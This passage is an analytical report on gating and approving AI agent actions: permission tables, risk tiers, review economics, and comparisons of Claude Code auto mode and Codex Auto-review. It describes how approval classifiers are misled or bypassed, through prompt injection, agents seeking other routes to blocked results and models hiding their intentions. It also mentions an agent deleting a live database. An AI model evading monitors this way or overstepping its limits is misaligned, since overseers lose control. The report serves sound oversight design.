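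Tracking combinations of actions can make agents less useful and add work. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a gate that compares each request with everything the agent has already done in the session. On 949 test cases, agents under this gate scored 8.6 percentage points lower for usefulness in one setting and 13.9 points lower in another. *ToolGuardian* (2026) found that running such rules took negligible time, while writing them, defining exceptions and checking the results took most of the effort.

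Even a gate that tracks each case carefully cannot detect violations that show up only across cases. Suppose the shop wants voucher amounts to depend only on what went wrong with the order, but the coordinator sends $10 vouchers to customers in wealthy postcodes and $5 vouchers to everyone else. Each voucher is within the limit, so the violation appears only when somebody compares two customers with the same complaint and different postcodes.

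Pandey and colleagues prove that a gate that examines one run at a time cannot catch this kind of violation without also blocking acceptable behaviour. The rule says that two runs with the same request and the same permitted facts must produce the same disclosure. A single run cannot break that rule, so a gate that never blocks an acceptable run must let every run through. An auditor can instead give the desk pairs of invented cases that differ only in the postcode. Because models' answers vary randomly, the auditor needs many pairs, and even then the result is statistical evidence rather than proof.

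The table also doesn't check the content of permitted messages. *DelegateGuard* proves that a gate which ignores the content and quantity of data cannot prevent leaks to a destination that is both authorised and visible to outsiders. For example, the coordinator has to write to customers, and the table alone cannot stop it from including another customer's address.

### Blocking a proposal or correcting it

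When a proposal breaks a rule, the gate can refuse it or change it to comply. In *Organizational Control Layer*, Shi, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested the difference in price negotiations. Their control layer, OCL, intercepts each proposal from an AI seller and approves it, revises it, blocks it or escalates it to a higher authority.

The seller faced 50 difficult buyers, which a language model had written after the researchers studied real bargaining conversations. Ten pushed for extremely low prices, ten tried to get the seller's bank details, ten tried to override the seller's instructions, ten stayed vague and ten wasted time. The seller's lowest acceptable price was $90, the buyer's highest was $120, and the opening price was $180. Each negotiation could last up to ten rounds.

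In the main test with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the seller without OCL broke at least one constraint in 88% of negotiations, with 205 violations in all. It reached a deal in 94%, but only 12% ended in a valid deal, one without any violation. With OCL there were no violations, and 96% ended in a valid deal. A separate test compared six arrangements on the same 50 buyers:

| Arrangement | Negotiations with a violation | Valid deals | Average rounds |
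|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 94% | 6% | 3.08 |
| Stated rules only | 98% | 2% | 3.04 |
| Price-floor guard | 42% | 50% | 3.32 |
| Reference monitor, blocking only | 0% | 62% | 8.42 |
| OCL, blocking only | 0% | 60% | 8.54 |
| OCL with correction | 0% | 94% | 3.08 |

Putting the rules in the prompt did not help. The difference between 94% and 98% is only two negotiations, too few to show that stating the rules made the seller worse. Blocking prevented every recorded violation, but many negotiations then ended without a deal. Correction recovered most of those deals and kept the negotiations short.

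The 0% figures are unsurprising because the gate enforced the same constraints that the researchers used to score violations. A gate that refuses every price below $90 will produce no sales below $90. The rise in valid deals from 60% to 94% is more informative, since a gate that refused everything would also produce zero violations, but no valid deals.

In the experiment, "escalation" meant that if the seller offered $85, a fixed rule changed the offer to $90, without involving a person or a more capable model. The study therefore provides evidence for automatic price correction, but not for how well a supervisor would handle the difficult cases. A buyer who noticed the pattern could also keep bidding low to get the minimum price, which Shi and colleagues did not test.

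The seller's average reward with GPT-5.4 fell by about a third, from 26.95 to 18.39. It also fell with Google's Gemini-3.1 but rose slightly with Alibaba's Qwen-3.5. The reward is the profit above $90, minus 0.1 for each round. Shi and colleagues argue that violations had inflated the uncontrolled seller's reward, which is plausible because selling above the buyer's budget would raise it. The formula also counts a sale below $90 as zero profit rather than a loss, which makes the uncontrolled seller's results look better than they were. The fall is therefore weak evidence of lost business, but a company should measure its own profits before it adopts such a rule.

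A valid deal isn't always the best outcome. Twenty of the 50 buyers were trying to obtain bank details or take control of the seller. With correction, all but three negotiations ended in a valid deal, so at least 17 of those 20 buyers completed a purchase. A real shop might prefer to send such buyers to a person.

At the refund desk, the gate should correct a proposal only when the shop knows it wants the corrected version. For example, the gate can round an amount to whole cents. If the payments agent proposes a $70 refund on a $48 kettle, the gate should return the proposal with the reason for rejecting it rather than reduce the amount to $48, because such a large error suggests that the agent has misunderstood the case.

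### What zero failures in 50 cases can prove

Even without these problems, 50 negotiations with no violations would leave considerable uncertainty about the true violation rate. If that rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in 50 cases is (1 − p)^50. If p is 6%, that chance is about 4.5%, so such a system would pass the test about once in 22 attempts. The usual 95% upper limit on p, the value at which the chance is exactly 5%, is about 5.8%.

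*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives a shortcut called the rule of three. If no events occur in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n, or 6% for 50 cases. A shop that wants to show a rate below 1% needs about 300 cases with no events, and a rate below 0.1% needs about 3,000. The limit applies only if the test cases resemble the real ones. Fifty buyers written by a model in five equal groups are not a random sample of customers, so the true rate in a shop could be higher than 6%.

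### When the gate sends too much to people

A gate can also hold a request for human review when the rules do not settle it. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, built a gate with three decisions, in which deny overrides review and review overrides allow. It sends an unfamiliar action to review, whereas Uchibeke's gate would refuse it. It also sends an action to review if a required piece of evidence, such as a change approval, is missing, even if the action comes with ten other documents.

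The gate allowed no unsafe actions across 60,000 synthetic cases. With the evidence check removed, it wrongly allowed 28.7% of cases, and with the rule that deny takes priority removed, 21.2%. But the answer key followed the same rules as the gate, so these figures mainly reflect how often the test cases depended on each rule. They are weak evidence of how much each rule would matter in a company.

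In a smaller test, two people independently labelled 150 invented cases based on EU and Austrian law, and agreed on every one. The gate matched their decisions in 80% of cases. In the other 30 cases, it sent actions to review that both people would have allowed. Two general-purpose policy engines, OPA and Cedar, made the same number of errors in the same direction, which suggests that the strictness of the written policies caused them. An ordinary language model, Gemma 4 31B, matched the people in 97% of cases. It made no unsafe approvals either, although it sent three cases to review that the people would have refused.

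Only 70 of the 150 cases called for a refusal or a review, so the true rate of unsafe approvals among such cases could still be about 4% even though none occurred. This is too uncertain to treat a language model as a safe replacement for the gate. The gate sent 30 of the 80 harmless cases to a person, which shows that fixed rules can waste a great deal of a supervisor's time. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues propose more specific policies for low-risk actions, without weakening the rule that deny comes first.

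## Deciding which cases need a stricter path

When a gate sends harmless cases to a person, as Mohsenzadegan and colleagues' gate did with 30 of 80, that person has less attention for the dangerous ones. A company can ration that attention by sorting actions into tiers and handling all actions in a tier with the same strictness.

### Building the tiers

For each action in the permission table, the designer imagines the worst version that the gate would still allow, then works out how much harm it would do and whether anyone could undo it. This determines the action's default tier. Triggers, which are features of a single case, can move that case to a stricter tier. They should never move it to a looser one, because a persuasive customer or an overconfident model could then get a case out of review. If several triggers apply, the case goes to the strictest of their tiers.

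The gate has to assign the tier, because an agent that classified its own actions would be choosing how closely people supervise it. The designer should merge tiers that lead to the same handling. Before the scheme goes live, the designer can run last month's cases through it and count how many would have reached a person.

### Triggers that a program can test

Irreversibility is the easiest trigger to write down, because the designer can label each tool in advance. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments as irreversible actions that may need human approval. Applied literally at a refund desk, this rule would require the supervisor to approve every reply to a customer. Labels can also miss actions that are irreversible. Deleting a file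 is reversible only while somebody keeps a backup, and a tool labelled reversible will still carry that label if the backups stop.

A program can also compare an amount of money with a limit, or count the people or records that an action would affect. For a database change, it can count the affected rows in a dry run. Limits on money miss serious harms that involve small sums, such as a $24 refund for a toaster that gave someone a shock. They also encourage splitting payments, because two payments of $150 each stay under a $200 limit.

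To detect actions that reach outside the system, the gate compares each action's destination with a list. IMDA's risk factors treat access to external systems as increasing both the possible damage, because an agent can leak data or overload someone else's service, and the likelihood of trouble, because outside text may contain hostile instructions. The trigger wrongly flags routine work when an agent's job is outside contact. Like the permission table, it also doesn't check the content of messages to approved addresses.

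A counter is enough to detect repeated refusals. Several refusals in one case may mean that an agent is trying other routes to a forbidden result. IMDA suggests alerts for attempted unauthorised access and for repeated failed tool calls. Outages also cause failed calls, so the counter should separate the gate's refusals from technical errors. It should also count by case rather than by agent, because otherwise three agents could each try once without triggering an alert.

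### Unfamiliar input

A program can detect some kinds of unfamiliarity, such as a reason code that isn't on the list, a new language or a delivery route twice as long as the median. A model has to judge whether a customer's story is of a new kind, because that depends on what the story means. Past cases seem to help with that judgement. In *LoMASA* (2026), a test of agents that prepare sales quotes, showing the model eight earlier cases raised its accuracy on escalation decisions from 71.6% to 89.7% but hardly changed its accuracy on quoting decisions.

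Unfamiliarity is an imperfect sign of risk, though. A rule that escalates unfamiliar cases would send the supervisor a week of ordinary complaints after a product launch, and it could miss a fraudster who copies an ordinary complaint.

### Low confidence

A model can report how sure it is, and a program can compare that number with a threshold. This helps only if the number reflects how likely the model is to be right. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight models on decisions that people had already made, such as whether a lender approved a loan or whether readers found a comment toxic. Each model predicted the decision, usually with a note giving the accuracy of a simple statistical rule on that type of case, and then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate.

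The models differed widely in how much accuracy they needed before they acted. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when accuracy was 53%, and the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. For two other models, this threshold was estimated at above 100%, so they would escalate more than half of their cases even with perfect accuracy, according to the fitted line. Neither a model's size nor its developer predicted its threshold.

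DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the note and inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%). A model's average can hide errors on particular types of case. GPT-5-mini's estimated accuracy averaged 80%, close to its true 78%, but it was 38 percentage points too low on one type of loan case and 27 points too high on one type of comment.

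Telling models how much worse a wrong answer is than an escalation helped only some of them. If a wrong answer is four times as bad, the model should escalate whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 62.0% of the time without this information, 63.9% with it, and 78.8% when it also used extended reasoning. GPT-5-mini went from 64.7% to 75.8%, and to 87.1% with more reasoning. Training Qwen3.5-9B to write out the calculation brought it to almost 100%. But when the prompt didn't state how accurate the model was, the trained model invented a wrong figure and calculated correctly from it. At the four-to-one ratio, it was then right only 48% to 68% of the time. This suggests that a company should measure error rates for each type of case and give them to the model, instead of asking the model to estimate them. None of the eight models tested is among the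 strongest of late 2026, so testing the model in use matters more than these exact figures.

A model's internal probabilities may be more reliable than its stated confidence. In *LoMASA*, the model's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 12.5 percentage points on average. The probabilities it assigned to its possible answers differed by only 1.6 points, and they also ranked the likely errors better. Developers can use these probabilities only if the model's supplier makes them available.

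How well a system identifies its own doubtful cases can matter as much as its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. For both to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

### Disagreement and stronger models

A program can compare two models' answers if they are amounts or choices from a list. If they are paragraphs, another model has to judge whether they conflict. Direct tests of disagreement as an escalation trigger are hard to find, but it misses cases in which both models are wrong, so its value depends on how often their errors coincide. Suppose two models each get 10% of yes-or-no decisions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 1% of cases, so disagreement exposes nine in ten of the first model's errors and sends 18%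 of all cases to review. If they share half of their errors, disagreement exposes only half of the first model's errors and sends 10% of cases to review.

Escalation can also go from a cheap model to a stronger one. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested this on scoring students' work, using the small model's confidence to decide which answers to escalate. With Claude Haiku as the small model, the pair matched the large model's accuracy at close to the small model's cost. Gemini Lite had the most to gain from help, but its confidence varied too little to separate hard cases from easy ones. GPT Nano's confidence did separate them, but the model was underconfident and escalated 47% of its decisions.

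A stronger model may also add nothing. In a subset of 30 sales episodes, *LoMASA* compared 53 of the small model's own decisions with those of a larger model, and the two agreed on all of them. Using the larger model for everything raised the median decision time from 2.74 to 46.93 seconds. In the full test, the larger model settled only 1.5% of quoting decisions itself and mostly delayed cases that went to a person anyway. A company should check on its own cases whether the stronger model improves the decisions.

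### Small steps that add up

The student essay *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) argues that people authorise tasks and software checks single operations, but harm arises from the combined outcome of many operations. An approval record could list 47 separate approvals without showing what they would lead to together. Huang therefore criticises Singapore's framework for relying mostly on identifying risky actions in advance.

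The argument is sound, but the essay's main example, the Replit deletion, doesn't support it well. Deleting a live database is a single destructive act, even though the data turned out to be recoverable, and a trigger on that act could have stopped it. The customer who could get both a refund and a free kettle is a better example, since neither step looks wrong alone.

The gate can test for accumulation by keeping running totals for each customer and agent over a fixed period, as well as for each item. But the totals cover only what the designer thought to count, and a thief can wait for the period to end before taking more. Long legitimate jobs also trigger the check. Huang favours having the user approve the intended end state before work begins. For a returned item, that could be "the customer has her money or a working kettle, but not both", which a program can check before the case closes.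 If nobody can write the end state as a test, a model has to compare the whole series of actions with the original request, and the model's judgement also needs testing.

### When a review is worth its cost

A trigger identifies a case that might need review. Whether review is worth it depends on four numbers: the probability p that the action is harmful, the loss L if it goes ahead, the approver's catch rate k, and the cost c of one review. Without review, the expected loss is p × L. With review, the company pays c and still suffers the harm that the approver misses, so the expected cost is c + (1 − k) × p × L. Review is cheaper when

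p × L × k > c

A $5,000 payment with a 0.2% chance of being fraudulent carries an expected loss of $10. An approver who catches half of fraudulent payments saves $5 on average per review, so a $4 review is worth doing. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the review saves only $1.36, less than it costs. The break-even catch rate is 40%, which the company can compare with its own approvers' results on planted errors.

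DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assume that the approver catches every error, so k disappears from the rule and the agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 − c/L. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) drops that assumption and lowers the threshold to 1 − r − c/L, where r is the share of reviewed items that are still wrong. If r is 3% and a review costs 2% of the loss, only items with less than a 95% chance of being right should go to review.

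Review can make results worse, because approvers sometimes overturn good decisions. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) simulated review of a model's doubtful cases, using environmental data rather than agents. The model alone was 92.7% accurate. Accuracy fell to 91.3% with a reviewer who was right 90% of the time and rose to 93.6% with one who was right 95% of the time. A company can account for this risk by adding the expected cost of wrongly blocked actions to c.

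A longer review costs more but also catches more defects. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave AI reviewers a fixed number of lookups to check drafts containing planted defects. With 25 defective drafts at each level, they caught none of the defects with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. For the $10 expected loss above, if each lookup costs $1, one lookup saves a net $2.20 and nine save only $1. At 50 cents each, nine lookups are the best choice. It therefore makes sense to compare several depths of review before deciding that review isn't worth its cost.

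One unreviewed error can spoil later actions, which the rule misses because it treats cases as separate. In the model in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), each unreviewed action does more harm as the share of unreviewed actions rises. In the paper's low-stakes example, the basic harm per action is only about a third of the cost of review, yet the total cost is lowest when about a fifth of actions are reviewed. This result depends on how fast errors spread, which few companies will have measured, and the model assumes that review catches every error.

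If review costs more than it saves, the expected loss of $10 remains. The company can forbid the action, which makes sense if the action is worth less than $10. It can cap the amount, and at the same probability of fraud, a $500 limit reduces the expected loss to $1. Or it can make the action reversible, for example by holding each payment for a day so that a customer's complaint or a later check can still stop it. Some decisions should go to a person regardless of this calculation, because the law requires it or because nobody can put a sensible price on the harm.

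### How many cases people can review

Suppose a system takes 1,000 actions an hour and escalates 10% of them, and each escalation takes two minutes to review. That is 200 minutes of review every hour, enough to occupy 3.3 people without breaks, so the company needs at least four reviewers. One full-time reviewer can handle 30 cases an hour, or 3% of the actions. If the number of reviewers is fixed, their time is best used on the cases with the largest p × L × k per minute of review.

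More escalation can also make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that safety peaks before every case is escalated. In the cost rule, each extra case lowers k for all the others. People also disagree about which cases to escalate. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not, their agreement scored 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Managers may likewise disagree about whether the tiers are too strict or too loose, so somebody has to decide and write down the reason.

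Approval requests can be reduced by letting each approval cover more than one action. IMDA describes the defaults in CodeBuddy, a coding agent from Tencent. Reading files needs no approval, approval to edit files lasts for one session, and approval for a shell command can be permanent for that command or project. A permanent approval may later cover something the person who gave it never considered, so CodeBuddy can ask again if an approved command has a suspicious addition.

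### Published schemes

Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, divide rules into hard and soft. Breaking a hard rule always leads to a block or escalation. Breaking a soft rule produces a warning, which the system may weigh together with a language model's assessment before it allows or escalates the action. Hard rules cover payments above a limit, emails to recipients outside a trusted list and commands that rewrite a code project's history, while a soft rule covers trading in volatile shares. The system checks destructive commands both ways, first with a fixed test and then with a model's judgement.

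This division matches the one between triggers that a program can test and triggers that need a model, but it doesn't determine how strict each rule should be. For example, the framework's table of policies blocks an agent from reading credential files, while its sample rule for the same files requires human approval. Cheng and colleagues say they have not yet tested the framework in a working deployment.

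Singapore's framework is broader and leaves more to the company. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026 and updated it on 5 June. It advises companies to require approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, atypical behaviour and anything the user has chosen to reserve, but it sets no amounts. It also advises denying an action by default if the approver is unreachable or no approval policy covers it. The framework may soon change. CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reported on 7 October that the government was reviewing its frameworks for agents. A week later, IMDA announced a testing guide for agents and an accreditation scheme for testing firms, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026).

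The most concrete tiers in Singapore's framework come from Dayos, a business software company that uses an agent for its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, on its own, with a sample audited every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The last criterion takes the approver's limits into account, as the cost rule does.

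Dayos puts access requests in the lowest tier because it treats them as fully reversible. That looks doubtful, since withdrawing access doesn't take back what someone has already read. IMDA reports that the agent saved Dayos $121,000 a year in licence fees, but gives no error rate for any tier.

### The refund desk's tiers

In an audit of past cases, 1% of the refunds the verifier passed were wrong. The supervisor catches half of the errors the shop plants to test her, and each two-minute review costs $1 of her time. A review therefore saves an average of 1% × 0.5 × the refund, which is more than $1 for refunds above $200. The shop applies that limit to each customer's total over 30 days, so customers can't avoid review by splitting a claim.

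| Tier | Cases | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Refunds that keep the customer's 30-day total at $200 or less, and replacements and vouchers within their limits | Holds refunds until 6 p.m., then pays them under the supervisor's standing approval. She can cancel any of them first, and checks a random 5% of routine cases |
| Approval | A 30-day total above $200, a reason that is not on the list, one version rejected by the verifier, or two refusals by the gate | Waits for the supervisor to approve this exact version |
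| Takeover | A report of shock or injury, a request to pay a different card, suspected fraud, two versions rejected by the verifier, or four refusals by the gate | Blocks payments, replacements and vouchers until the supervisor has dealt with the problem |
| Forbidden | Changes to payment details, logs, permissions or tiers | Refuses and logs the attempt |

The gate checks the totals, reasons and counts itself. To detect reports of injury and signs of fraud, it relies on a model to read the customer's message, and it also searches the message for words such as "shock", "burn" and "smoke" in case the model misses one. The shop records the agents' stated confidence but doesn't act on those figures until it has compared a few hundred of them with the audited results.

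Of last month's cases, 80% would have been routine, 18% would have needed approval and 2% would have needed a takeover. The supervisor would spend 32 minutes a day on the random sample, 144 minutes on approvals and 80 minutes on takeovers (ten minutes each), a little over four hours in total. If she is away, the gate holds everything above the routine tier.

Suppose a customer returns four $60 lamps over two weeks, one at a time, each with a plausible complaint. The first three refunds are routine and bring her total to $180. The fourth would bring it to $240, so the gate holds it and shows the supervisor all four claims together.

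## Choosing who approves: people, models or both

For tiers that require approval, the company can have a person accept or refuse each proposed action, or give that decision to a separate model that has no part in the task. It can also combine the two, so that the model decides most cases and a person takes the ones it refuses too often or cannot settle. Nearly all the measurements of these options come from coding agents, which may request permission from their users dozens or hundreds of times a day.

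### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user before running most commands or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August. A careful person would also accept most requests, because most are harmless, but many people stop reading them, a habit known as approval fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

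Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on the code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of the reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The typical change did not get smaller. Nor had reviewers simply become more lenient overall, since approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. However, the agents may have started to write better code, and the study did not measure code quality.

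Even an attentive person may not understand what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a person who approves "python3 setup.py" approves whatever code that file contains.

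People who tire of permission prompts may switch them off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips them. For many users, the realistic alternative to having a model approve actions is therefore having no approver.

### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, a second model called the classifier approves actions in place of the user. It is now the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Anthropic's *permission modes*, part of the product's documentation, gives the order of decisions:

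1. Claude Code applies the written rules. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule sends it to the user, and a narrow allow rule lets it through. Auto mode ignores allow rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code.
2. It allows most reading, and most edits to files in the project folder, without review.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including shell commands and network requests.
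4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to decide. Once the user approves an action, auto mode resumes.

The classifier in the March design has two stages. The first outputs only "block" or "allow" and is biased towards blocking. The second uses more careful reasoning, but only on actions the first flagged.

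The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (apart from read-only lookups) and the project's instruction file. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations, because the agent could use them to mislead the classifier, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. It also removes the results of tool calls, which may contain hostile instructions from a web page or file. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

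Without the agent's explanations and tool results, the classifier can't always check where the agent got a detail. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the agent may have found it in a list or made it up. But when Anthropic tested adding the explanations and tool results, the classifier got worse at judging actions that went beyond the user's request. When given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest of these actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

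Consent must be specific to clear a block. A user who writes "you can force-push", meaning that the agent may overwrite a project's shared history, must also name the branch. The classifier also respects limits such as "don't push", but the message that set the limit may disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends using a deny rule to enforce any limit that must hold.

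Delegation needs extra checks because a helper agent receives the coordinator's instruction as if it came from the user. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the helper starts, each action the helper takes, and the finished work. If the classifier flags the finished work, the coordinator still gets the helper's report, with a warning attached.

Nobody is there to take over an unattended run when the agent reaches the limit on blocked actions. In March, Claude Code ended such runs at that point. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working, so a company that leaves agents running overnight may want to add its own rule for stopping them.

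### How Auto-review decides

In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex, which sends most of Codex's approval requests to a second Codex agent instead of a person. Codex works freely inside a sandbox but must ask before it crosses the sandbox's limits, for example to reach a blocked website or edit a file elsewhere on the computer. The second agent can approve these requests but cannot change the limits themselves, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

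This reviewer receives more than Claude Code's classifier does, as the documentation from May 2026 shows:

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most actions that no rule settles, except reading and editing project files | Requests to cross the sandbox's limits, and some calls to outside tools |
| Material shown | User's messages, tool calls, project instructions | User's messages, agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their results |
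| Material withheld | Agent's explanations, tool results | Agent's hidden reasoning |
| Return to a person | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

The Codex reviewer can check whether a job number came from a real list, and it can occasionally look up missing facts. But this access can also expose it to hostile text in a tool result or a persuasive update from the agent.

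When the reviewer refuses an action, Codex receives the reason and an instruction not to seek the same result another way. It must find a safer alternative or ask the user. Too many refusals end the current turn. The user can then approve a single retry of one refused action, but the reviewer checks the request again, and the user cannot override some refusals.

### What people and the classifier caught

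In Anthropic's August study, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on a coding task in a purpose-built environment. Partway through, the text of one ordinary permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous could run. The research vendor recorded whether each tester approved the request. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured.

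People stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them stopped, and the remaining two numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

If a person had also reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the total number of commands stopped would have risen only from 937 to 943. That is six of the classifier's 116 misses, compared with about 16 if people's catches had been independent of the classifier's. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too, and two models can likewise miss the same commands.

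People caught about 17% of dangerous prompts early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed level. This fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. Testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

This is a developer's study of its own product, published to justify a new default. The testers had no project of their own to lose, so the owner of a live database might read requests more carefully than they did. The 97% approval rate among real users doesn't show whether that is true, because nobody knows how many dangerous requests those users saw. The comparison also covered only dangerous commands, so the result needs to be read alongside a false-block rate, the share of harmless actions wrongly stopped.

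Anthropic has some evidence from real work. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 for harm, all of which its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These users had something at stake, which answers part of the objection. But they had chosen their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work. The percentages also don't measure how often each kind of session gets flagged.

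### Why the March figures differ

In March, Anthropic reported that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones. The first figure comes from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. The second comes from 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be between about 10% and 30%.

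The August result implies a miss rate of 11%, but this doesn't show that the classifier had improved since March. The August commands were obviously dangerous, whereas the danger in the March cases often depended on what the user had agreed to. For example, an agent told to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) might force-push, which the user had not mentioned. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent.

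The March cases also cannot show how people compare with the classifier. Anthropic collected them from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out anything nobody noticed.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. The user's aim was clear, but the request left open which systems the agent could touch or how much risk it could take. Auto mode missed most of the actions it should have stopped, a far higher share than in Anthropic's tests. This was partly because agents could get the same result through edits to project files, which the classifier doesn't check. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figure to the kind of work they tested and don't regard the two as contradictory. Anthropic has added rules since the test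 in April, but the results still suggest that a company should test an approver on the company's own vague instructions, because a good score on obvious dangers may not carry over to them.

### How seldom Codex stops

In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that Codex stopped for a person about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. They illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of those and refused seven. Codex found a safer way after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after three.

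In a separate sample of requests to leave the sandbox, the reviewer approved 99.1%. OpenAI reasonably treats this as a measure of convenience, but it can't show good judgement. An approver that accepted everything would score higher than both the model and people, who approved 97%. A high rate can therefore come from inattention as well as smooth operation, even though only people's rate looks like inattention. Only tests with known dangerous actions can distinguish the two.

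OpenAI's tests of that kind used artificial cases. The reviewer refused 90.3% of actions that overstepped the user's request. It was also tested on prompt injection attacks, which hide hostile instructions in material the agent reads. It refused 99.3% of these attacks in the three most serious categories and 90.2% across all categories. Trębacz and colleagues report that attackers in their own tests misled the reviewer into approving some commands. They warn that Auto-review does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, since such a model could make a request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

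Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm, to compare Claude's auto mode with OpenAI's Auto-review on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But with no approver, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate without review was 19.03%, so Auto-review cut successful attacks by more than two-thirds. The test therefore gives better evidence for Auto-review as an approver than for auto mode, although fewer attacks succeeded against Claude. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

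### Why most alarms are false

Suppose agents take 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and a classifier catches 89% of the dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the harmless ones. These rates come from different tests, so the example is only illustrative.

- True alarms: 0.89 × 10 = 8.9, or about 9.
- False alarms: 0.004 × 9,990 = 39.96, or about 40.
- Missed dangerous actions: about 1.

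Only about 18% of the 49 alarms are real. In general, if d is the share of actions that are dangerous, k the catch rate and f the false-block rate, the share of alarms that are real is

d × k / (d × k + (1 − d) × f)

The share of alarms that are real falls as dangerous actions become rarer, even if the classifier is just as good. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the classifier raises 40 false alarms and at most about one real one per 10,000 actions.

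Auto mode's two stages reflect this problem. In the March tests, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the overstepping ones. That would mean about 849 false alarms in the 10,000 actions. The second stage would reduce them to 40, but the system would miss about one more of the ten dangerous actions.

The company must then decide whether alarms go to a person or back to the agent. If a person spends two minutes on each, the 49 alarms take a little over an hour and a half, whereas reviewing all 10,000 actions would take 333 hours. But four out of five alarms are false, so the person may start approving flagged actions without checking them properly. Auto mode and Auto-review instead return most refusals to the agent. A false alarm then leads to one retry, and the person is alerted only after repeated refusals. However, the agent may look for another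 way to reach the same forbidden result.

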